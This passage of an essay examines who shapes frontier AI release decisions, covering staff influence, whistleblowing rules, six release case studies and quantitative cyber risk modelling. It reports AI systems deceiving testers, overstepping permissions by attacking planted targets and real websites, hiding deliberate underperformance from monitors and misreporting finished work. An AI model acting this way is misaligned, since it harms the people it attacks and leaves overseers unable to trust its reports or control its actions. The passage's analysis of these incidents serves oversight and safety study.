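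Lecture slides from Columbia University use a simple version in which the risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual response and its ideal one. If the evaluator always wants a response 0.05 higher than the executive does, she can credibly use at most three grades. With a gap of 0.1, she can use two, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and he responds as if the risk were 0.15 or 0.65. Once the gap reaches 0.25, he learns nothing from her.

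Kono and Kandori's (2021) *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* corrects errors in the original proof, but the theorem stands. Crawford and Sobel also showed that, under some further assumptions, advice becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences get closer.

All of this depends on the executive being unable to check what the evaluator reports. If he can rerun a test, or trace a number in a risk model to its source, the evaluator can't inflate the result and he has less reason to discount it. With a readable risk model, staff could therefore lose some real authority but communicate more of what they know.

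Detail can also be lost before anyone writes a report. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) studies advisers who choose how much to learn when learning takes resources. They report everything they find, but they study less in the first place. At an AI company, the missing detail would be a test that nobody ran, which is much harder for an executive to notice than a vague sentence in a report.

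A formal recommendation gives staff more influence than a report of results, because a leader who rejects it has to take responsibility for doing so. At OpenAI, for example, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation is already in writing if the chief executive overrules it. Aghion and Tirole add that leaders may want a reputation for intervening only in important matters, since this encourages staff to take the initiative. A frontier release is an important matter, so this restraint probably protects staff choices about testing more than it protects advice to cancel a launch.

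### Ethics staff and product launches

Older fieldwork at technology companies found that leaders who lacked knowledge often didn't defer to staff who had it, contrary to what the theory suggests. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. They contacted more than 150 people, but many refused, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers.

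The companies in the study had from about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees, and the disputes were largely about fairness in ordinary products. The study is therefore a historical record that applies to frontier releases only by analogy.

Product managers controlled the time and money that ethics work needed. They were usually friendly but resisted advice that would delay a launch, and teams often asked for a review only after they had trained the model. One director told the researchers that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because launches already had their own reviews and metrics. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. He lacked the fairness team's knowledge but didn't defer to it, apparently because he thought he learned enough from the launch process.

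Demands for numbers made it harder for technical staff to influence decisions. A former intern said he had to show that a company would lose more money by leaving a product alone than by slowing down its users' activity. He never saw evidence that strong, and without it the product stayed as it was. Engineers at NASA had faced a similar demand for proof decades earlier. When another participant recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked him whether the threshold was 80% or 85%, and he often had no clear answer.

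Staff also wanted numbers of their own. An interviewee called Dave remembered being told that everything would change if the chief executive ever made ethics one of the company's headline metrics. A number can evidently give staff more influence when leaders have already agreed to act on it, but it becomes an obstacle when leaders ask for one only after someone objects.

The interviewees won some arguments, usually when they got involved early or, as Ahlawat and colleagues also found, when they presented a problem as one of product quality. But they relied heavily on personal relationships, which frequent reorganisations broke up. The intern had three bosses in three months. Dave left his company because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch, with no protection if he did.

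Safety staff at frontier AI companies are in a stronger position than this, because published frameworks require reports from them and some of their chief executives talk about catastrophic risk themselves. But the staff face the same launch pressure, and the competition is probably fiercer.

### Protest and departure

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation is going wrong. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Leaders take objections more seriously when they believe the objectors might leave. But if leaving is too easy, the organisation may lose the people who would have objected most effectively. Loyalty helps by keeping them there long enough to object.

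In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft had offered them jobs, which made the threat unusually believable. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

This is the clearest case of staff overcoming formal authority at a frontier company, but the dispute was about who led OpenAI, and the staff who signed the letter didn't ask for any change to a release. They were also defending their chief executive against the board that was supposed to oversee him. Many of them expected to sell shares in the company soon, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they thought about safety. A board that wants to overrule a release will still have to consider whether the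 staff would comply.

The staff who left OpenAI in 2024 had less leverage. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's team on controlling future, much more capable AI, both left in May. Leike publicly complained that safety had lost out to new products. OpenAI dissolved the team. No release is known to have changed because they left, and the company lost two senior people who could have argued about later releases.

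Former staff had more success in changing the terms on which people left. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing their shares in the company. After press reports exposed this in May 2024, the company said it would not enforce the agreements. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "right to warn" letter, which asked for anonymous reporting channels and protection from retaliation. According to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, the signatories objected that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. Anthropic's current policy and California law both contain versions of what they asked for. The letter may have contributed to this, though the resemblance alone doesn't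 prove it. The letter sought changes in policy and didn't try to stop the release of a particular model.

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, was a much larger effort. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, so this was not simply a protest by staff against their leaders. OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories disagreed among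 themselves.

The letter has had some influence on the debate about what governments should do. Gottheimer (2026), a member of the US Congress, backed it in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* and called for mandatory rules. OpenAI also paused training that summer, but the letter does not seem to have been the cause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's explanation that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had forced the pause.

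Staff have also organised over how customers use models. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported that nearly a thousand employees urged the two companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on use. The conditions attached to access are one part of a release decision, but the signatories asked for a general policy rather than a change to one launch.

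We can't tell from these letters how much dissent there is inside the companies, because public dissent is an unrepresentative sample. Some staff stay quiet because they fear the consequences, and people are more likely to speak out if they have savings, good prospects elsewhere and no worries about a visa. Those who win an argument in private have no reason to publish it, so the public cases overrepresent arguments that staff lost.

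Many people signed one letter anonymously even though a chief executive had signed it by name. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list from the day the letter launched, when 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, had withheld their names. Some may only have wanted to avoid publicity, but if so many people are cautious about expressing an officially approved opinion, more would presumably be cautious about opposing their own company's release.

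### Reporting a problem without going public

In February 2026 Anthropic gave its staff an updated policy on reporting violations of its safety policy, and it published the update in March. The update expanded the reporting channels and let employees ask informally about a possible violation. Under the July version of the safety policy, staff can report a suspected violation, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must be able to send it to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate reports, to protect the people who make them from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

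The board receives a summary of reports every quarter. It hears sooner only if the company has confirmed a violation that involves a material safety risk. A report filed a week before a launch might therefore not reach the board until after the launch, unless the investigation is very quick.

The channel is also narrow. AIWI pointed out in an analysis of Anthropic's reporting policy that the policy is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, because other kinds of misconduct fall under separate, unpublished policies. More fundamentally, the channel covers only violations. An engineer may believe that a release follows every rule but is still a mistake, for example because the risk assessment uses an optimistic estimate. She then has no violation to report and has to make her case in the internal feedback on the Risk Report.

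Technical staff need to see the evidence behind a release decision to influence it. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest of that group receives a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some material is too sensitive to circulate widely as the company grows, which is reasonable. But it also relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer employees may now be able to do so.

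California's Senate Bill 53 also protects some staff who take concerns outside the company. Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

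Unlike Anthropic's channel, the law can therefore protect someone who reports a danger even if the company has followed its own rules. But the danger has to be severe, and these particular protections don't cover engineers in unrelated jobs or statements to journalists. A report doesn't suspend a launch, so its influence on a release depends on whether executives would rather delay than explain to the attorney general why they went ahead after a warning.

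## What is known about particular release decisions

Written rules and economic theory can only suggest who influences a release. Six decisions between 2022 and 2026 left enough of a public record to examine directly. For each one, it helps to know what evidence existed and who produced it, who recommended what, who decided, and what is still unknown.

Most of the record comes from people with an interest in how these decisions are seen. Companies publicise their restraint because a delayed or limited launch makes them look responsible and makes the model sound powerful. Leaks and public protests tend to reveal conflict, since people have little reason to talk about a release everyone agreed on. The six cases therefore can't show how often safety staff get their way.

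| Release | Main evidence | Who produced it | Recommendation on record | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Experience with an older model, plus human feedback | OpenAI | None | Senior executives | Free public access |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About a week of tests for catastrophic risk | OpenAI staff and outside testers | None published | OpenAI's leaders | Launch on the planned date |
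| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Biology tests, including a trial with human participants | Anthropic and outside testers | Apollo Research advised against releasing an early version | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the policy | Release with stronger safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Cyber tests and newly found software flaws | Anthropic and outside testers | None published | Nobody named | Access for selected organisations |
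| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Tests of cyber ability, behaviour and safeguards | OpenAI, a UK government institute and private firms | The Safety Advisory Group made one, but OpenAI has not published its text | "OpenAI leadership" | Release with limited cyber features |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Tests of honesty and of staying within permission | OpenAI | None published | Nobody named | Planned release dropped |

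### ChatGPT and GPT-4o

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It ran on a version of GPT-3.5, a model that developers could already use, so the main changes were the chat format and free access for anyone. The New York Times reported the following February that executives had told staff in mid-November, 13 days before the release, to release a chatbot quickly, partly because they feared that a rival would launch one first.

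Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when ChatGPT launched, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had no advance notice and learned about the launch on Twitter. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Toner left it, replied in The Economist that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Neither account is neutral, since Toner had voted to dismiss Sam Altman, and Taylor and Summers were defending a company they oversaw. But the accounts are compatible, because Taylor and Summers explained why managers might have considered the launch too minor to mention and didn't deny that the board wasn't told.

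Whoever classified ChatGPT as a minor research project had already made much of the decision to release it. OpenAI seems to have chosen the date because of competition. But nobody has published a safety recommendation from the month of the release, so there is no sign that OpenAI overruled an objection from safety staff to keep to its schedule.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported, largely from unnamed employees, that leaders had set the launch date first and that safety staff then had to fit a new set of tests for catastrophic risk into one week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The company replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the newspaper that the team had completed them, but that OpenAI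 was rethinking its approach.

The two sides broadly agree on the pace but disagree about whether it did any damage. OpenAI's later system card gives the company some support, since it rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion and "low" for the other three risks OpenAI tracked, and the rules at the time allowed the company to release a "medium" model. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that staff had worked from incomplete data before the launch, and that a fuller analysis afterwards put the model above an internal standard for persuasion. The rules would probably have permitted the launch anyway. Still, the tests had little chance of changing the decision, because a bad result late that week would have required leaders to cancel a launch they had already invited people to celebrate.

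### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under safeguards it called AI Safety Level 3, which included filters against help with biological and chemical weapons and better protection for the model's weights. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The company had ruled this out for every earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule it out.

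In one trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. That result alone didn't prove that the model had crossed the threshold for requiring safeguards. But under Anthropic's rule, anyone who wanted to launch without the safeguards would have had to rule out the danger, so staff who wanted them needed to show only that it was still possible.

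Anthropic also published an objection from outside the company. Apollo Research tested an early version of Opus 4, found that it often deceived people, and advised against releasing that version, even to Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic said it had since addressed the problem, and it released a later version. Few such recommendations from outsiders are public, though this one applied to a version that customers never received.

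About a week before the launch, Anthropic made its security standard easier to meet by excluding theft by some employees with access to the model's files. The company met the revised standard. The public record doesn't establish who asked for the change.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, after the model had found serious flaws in widely used operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The company stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. That executives chose it anyway suggests they took the danger seriously, but they could choose differently next time without breaking a rule.

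The restriction also had commercial advantages. A model that sounds too dangerous to sell attracts attention, and serving a small group of customers takes less computing capacity than serving the general public. These advantages don't show that the safety reasons were insincere. Anthropic hasn't disclosed who proposed the restriction, or whether anyone argued for a general release or for no release at all.

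### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has published more about GPT-6 Astra than is available for any of the other cases. On 7 August 2026, it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before, based on tests from the past few days and the views of experts, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber ability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls.

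Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and because of the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. OpenAI also now expects safety, security and research staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. The rule gives them some direct power over training and testing, but none over launches.

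OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI launched Astra two days later.

OpenAI's own staff seem to have produced the decisive evidence for the Critical rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. Staff therefore built a new test from flaws made public after the model's training data ended.

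Experts at the company also had Astra attack a hardened web browser in a laboratory, and they were not allowed to give it any ideas. The model broke in after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version.

Outside results alone might have led to a lower rating. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's longer internal experiments supplied the missing evidence, so the staff's freedom to choose tests probably made the company more cautious in this case.

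The evidence that Astra would stay within its permissions is harder to interpret. After the break-in, OpenAI's staff designed tests with planted targets that a model might attack instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the limitations section of the system card to explain that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings.

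The UK's AI Security Institute published less reassuring results on 28 September. In its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive software developers. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports these findings and adds that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation. That might make the behaviour less worrying, although the head of the institute's alignment testing pointed out that Astra also attacked targets it had described as real. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's executives had seen any of this before the launch.

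OpenAI wrote that an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient. This is the most explicit account of a decision in any of the six cases, and it matches the written procedure. But it leaves out the names of the people involved, whether any member of the group dissented, and what the board's committee did.

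The release terms look like a compromise between caution and usefulness. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration of an attack. Customers in Daybreak Blue, a programme for organisations that defend computer systems, get a version that completed 92%. OpenAI admitted that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

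OpenAI released Astra even though it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, which OpenAI disclosed that day in its *Safety overview* (2026). When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide the fact, OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The UK institute described its testing time as limited and didn't finish testing whether Astra could evade monitors during longer tasks. The launch date may have taken priority over finishing those tests, but the record doesn't settle that.

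### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

Less than four weeks after the Astra launch, OpenAI shelved the next version. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision on 28 September, and Ray (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation the same day in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The release had been days or weeks away, according to reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of the Journal's article.

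OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in interviews and statements that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes a statement in which Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority or for telling users what work it had done.

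Jain also described a trade-off between restraint and usefulness. A model that stops at every obstacle to ask for permission won't overstep, but it isn't much use. OpenAI calls the habit of giving up "laziness", and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. Its greater persistence may partly explain why it overstepped more often. Tests can measure both tendencies, but somebody at OpenAI had to judge how much overstepping was acceptable in return for a more useful model.

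No report has named the person who decided to cancel the release. NDTV Profit credited researchers with flagging the behaviour, and Jain gave the reasons, but neither fact shows who recommended or approved the cancellation. Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive or someone he designates would normally make that decision. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), written almost two months later, still attributed the cancellation only to the company.

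The effect of the safety argument is also hard to separate from that of other events that week. OpenAI had just apologised for hacking Australian government websites, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). Executives may have listened to safety staff more readily than they otherwise would have.

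Jackson doubts that OpenAI dropped the model for publicity, because many people who work on AI sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and investors seem to have been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. His main complaint is that a private company made the decision "seemingly" alone, when its competitors might not show the same restraint. He points to the financial pressure to launch, and expects that losing a model just before its annual developer conference will hurt OpenAI.

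The cancellation applied only to the public release. According to Israel National News, Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same underlying model.

One of those versions, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, the same day as OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people want. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to a passage of the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This is similar to one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

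The fault may well have been milder the second time, and OpenAI restricted the least guarded cyber features to a smaller group of customers. But Jain's public statements about GPT-6.1 Astra included no scores or passing mark, so outsiders can't tell whether the model had improved or OpenAI had lowered its standard. Bloomberg also noted that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, which raises questions about the timing.

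### When safety staff got their way

In the two oldest cases, ChatGPT and GPT-4o, the company put its schedule first. In the four since May 2025, the company accepted a delay, a restriction, extra safeguards or a cancellation. Safety staff may have gained influence, since the models have become more dangerous and the companies have published rules. But most of the information about the first two cases came from critics and unnamed employees, while most of it about the later four came from the companies themselves, so we can't tell whether the companies' behaviour changed or only the sources did.

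There is also no evidence in the later cases that an executive wanted the opposite outcome. If leaders and safety staff already agreed, the staff got what they wanted without having to persuade the leaders. Aghion and Tirole's theory allows for this, because people with similar aims do well whoever makes the final decision.

Staff seem to have had more influence when they didn't have to prove that a danger was real. For both Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra, the company acted as soon as it could not rule out a dangerous ability. The GPT-4o testers were in a much weaker position, because they would have needed to find clear evidence of danger within a week to have any chance of changing the release date.

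A middle option also made it easier for leaders to agree. They could strengthen the safeguards on Opus 4 and still sell it, and they could limit who used the most dangerous features of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave up an entire launch only with GPT-6.1 Astra, when it had GPT-6 Astra on the market and a replacement on the way. None of the six cases shows what a company would do if safety staff opposed its only competitive product for a year.

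### Test results and the probability of harm

The companies publicly justified the six decisions with test results, capability thresholds and judgements about whether safeguards were sufficient, and none of them cited a probability of harm. Anthropic used rough threat modelling to decide what level of help with biological weapons would matter, but it didn't publish a probability that someone would use Opus 4 to carry out an attack.

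OpenAI came closest to the structure of a quantitative risk model with GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-6 Astra System Card lists scenarios such as an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, or an intrusion into international finance with multibillion-dollar consequences. For each scenario, OpenAI assessed whether Astra would reduce the skill, time or money an attacker needs, but it published no likelihoods. OpenAI reports elsewhere that it estimates such probabilities, so executives may have seen figures in the unpublished Safeguards Report.

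Even a perfect test result may not rule out a sizeable risk. Suppose a model never attacks a planted target in 100 trials. If its true attack rate were 3%, this result would still occur about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so testers can't confidently exclude a rate that high. Over a million similar tasks, a 3% rate would mean about 30,000 attempted attacks, though some would fail and monitoring might stop others.

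A stated probability might not have helped the safety case in every dispute. The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra would be hard to include in a risk model, because a misleading report about finished work has no obvious path to mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Such a report could waste a customer's afternoon or hide a serious intrusion. If OpenAI had released every model whose calculated risk of catastrophe was below a set limit, GPT-6.1 Astra might have passed, and the researchers who flagged its behaviour would have needed another argument to stop the release.

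## How a quantitative risk model is built and who supplies its numbers

No company published a probability of harm for any of the six releases, so outsiders have no company risk model to examine. The most detailed public method comes from SaferAI, whose researchers also scored the companies' safety frameworks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks. SaferAI promotes this kind of modelling, but its researchers are open about how many of the numbers are educated guesses.

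The basic calculation multiplies four factors:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Researchers calculate the risk once for attackers without AI and once for attackers with it, and the difference is the marginal risk. The arithmetic is simple, so people influence the result by choosing which attacks to include and what value to enter for each factor.

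### Choosing the attacks and splitting them into steps

SaferAI began by describing attacks by attacker, target and method. It ranked attackers on an existing five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. It took the targets from American and British government lists of critical infrastructure, and the types of attack from research on real incidents. Categories like these allow about 560 combinations. The team kept nine after several rounds of discussion with four cybersecurity experts. The nine range from hobbyist phishing (messages that trick people into giving something away) to state espionage.

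To narrow the list to nine, Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that had been common in the past, removed unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and kept only those where they expected AI to give attackers noticeable help. These rules are sensible, but they make it hard for a completely new kind of attack to get onto the list. SaferAI acknowledges this bias and argues that novel attacks are probably a small part of the risk over the next twelve months.

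The team measured all harm in US dollars. For an attack on a hospital, this covers the ransom and repairs but may capture little of the harm to a patient whose operation the hospital cancels. SaferAI recognises that cyberattacks can injure or kill people, but chose dollars for simplicity. The process it describes has no stage at which patients, or others likely to suffer from an attack, could ask for a different measure.

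The researchers then split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics. An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the researchers multiply the chances of the steps together. If a group has a 50% chance of getting into a network, a 40% chance of then spreading through it, and a 20% chance of locking the files after that, its overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%.

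Dividing an attack into smaller steps makes each one easier for a specialist to estimate and to match to a test of an AI model. But Murray and colleagues warn that this leaves out routes nobody thought of, which an expert might have allowed for in a single overall estimate. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate neighbouring steps, so the combined figure may not describe any attack that could really happen. In the cyber study each step either succeeds or fails, so an engineer who had seen many intrusions partly succeed would have no way to record that experience.

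### Estimating harm without AI

SaferAI's researchers filled in the no-AI figures from incident reports, official statistics and publications by security companies. Much of this material was two or three years old, which suits a baseline because few attackers got much help from AI at the time.

One expert reviewed each baseline, and the team usually accepted the expert's suggested changes. To test whether reviewers would approve numbers without scrutiny, the researchers gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is a good check, but it tested only one reviewer, and it can't rule out that a reviewer may accept a plausible number he would never have chosen himself.

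Attackers and the companies they target have the best information, but attackers don't publish their failures and companies often hide attacks to protect their reputations. This gives security companies indirect influence over the baseline through their reports. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, that industry reports may overstate threats to increase demand. An inflated baseline could raise the estimated marginal risk if experts think of AI as multiplying existing attacks, or lower it if they estimate AI-assisted attacks separately.

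### Linking test scores to attacks

Nobody can observe how much an unreleased AI model would help criminals, so SaferAI uses test scores as indirect evidence. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen public tests and chose two. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. They rejected most of the others for using multiple-choice questions or relying on an AI model to mark the answers.

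They also wanted tests that are cheap to repeat on every new model. That ruled out having experts probe a model by hand and running trials that compare people working with and without AI, though SaferAI itself considers both kinds of evidence more comprehensive. The calculation would have excluded OpenAI's browser experiment with GPT-6 Astra, which seems to have mattered a good deal to Astra's "Critical" rating.

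Neither test covers deceiving people. Yet of the nine scenarios, phishing by hobbyists showed the largest increase in harm with the AI of late 2025. That result depends on a judgement that a model able to solve hacking puzzles of a given difficulty will also be good at writing convincing emails. The judgement may well be right, but the test scores don't establish it.

The evaluators who run the tests supply an input that every scenario depends on. If they fail to draw out a model's full ability, or if the model deliberately underperforms, all nine estimates will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this to be the largest source of uncertainty once the calculation includes it.

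### What the experts did

Someone then has to translate a test score into an attacker's chance of success. SaferAI does this through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from experts when data are lacking.

Experts see a task from one of the tests and assume it is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to complete one step of an attack. Each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. The experts discuss their reasons in a workshop led by people with strong forecasting records, then revise their estimates privately. The researchers combine the revised estimates.

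SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the cyber study, and nine took part. They worked on only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals lock the company's files and demand payment. The scenario had ten factors and each test supplied five tasks, so every expert had to make 50 estimates and then reconsider them. The work takes weeks or months and probably appeals more to researchers and consultants than to people who spend their days responding to attacks. The study describes no role for the owners of small companies, who would have to decide whether to pay.

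The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some of their answers look like mistakes. One expert put a factor at a third of its level without AI, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between how far the expert's estimates were from the group's average and how wide the expert's ranges were. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert always gave wider ranges when further from the group. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed. They may still have been right, since the whole group could be wrong, but it would be risky to give an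 expert more weight just for sounding certain.

### Language models as simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, play five invented cybersecurity experts. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the nine people. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%, but the quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies the factors, so these gaps grow quickly. If a simulated expert put the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage each at half the human figure, the estimated harm would be an eighth as large. In the study, the human estimate of the increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times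 the simulated one.

The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the people's did. They sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI, even though their instructions stated that it could do everything the weaker one could. SaferAI offers several explanations, including that the language model's assessment of the tasks' difficulty may have been more accurate than the researchers' ranking.

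For eight of the nine scenarios, the estimates of how much AI helps attackers came from Claude, which is made by Anthropic, a company whose own releases a risk model like this would assess. There is no sign that Claude favoured Anthropic, but low estimates of harm would suit any developer. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe this as circular and add that more capable models might recognise an evaluation and answer strategically. They still don't reject using AI for these estimates, because few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and their time is expensive.

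Simulated experts could let more organisations build risk models, though each model would draw on fewer people's judgement. A small nonprofit can't hire dozens of specialists for months, but it can run a language model thousands of times and publish its own risk estimate.

### Combining the estimates and reporting a range

SaferAI combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link quantities and the probabilities for each quantity depend on those that point to it. In the cyber study, arrows run from the test scores to the steps of the attack and the other factors, and these lead to the total harm. The network also handles alternative routes. If a group can try both a stolen password (30% chance of success) and a software flaw (20%), and the two attempts are independent, its chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%.

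A computer then simulates the result many times. On each run it picks one expert at random, with an equal chance for each, draws a value for every factor from that expert's range, and calculates the yearly harm. Because each run uses only one expert, it never combines a pessimist's number of attackers with an optimist's estimate of the damage.

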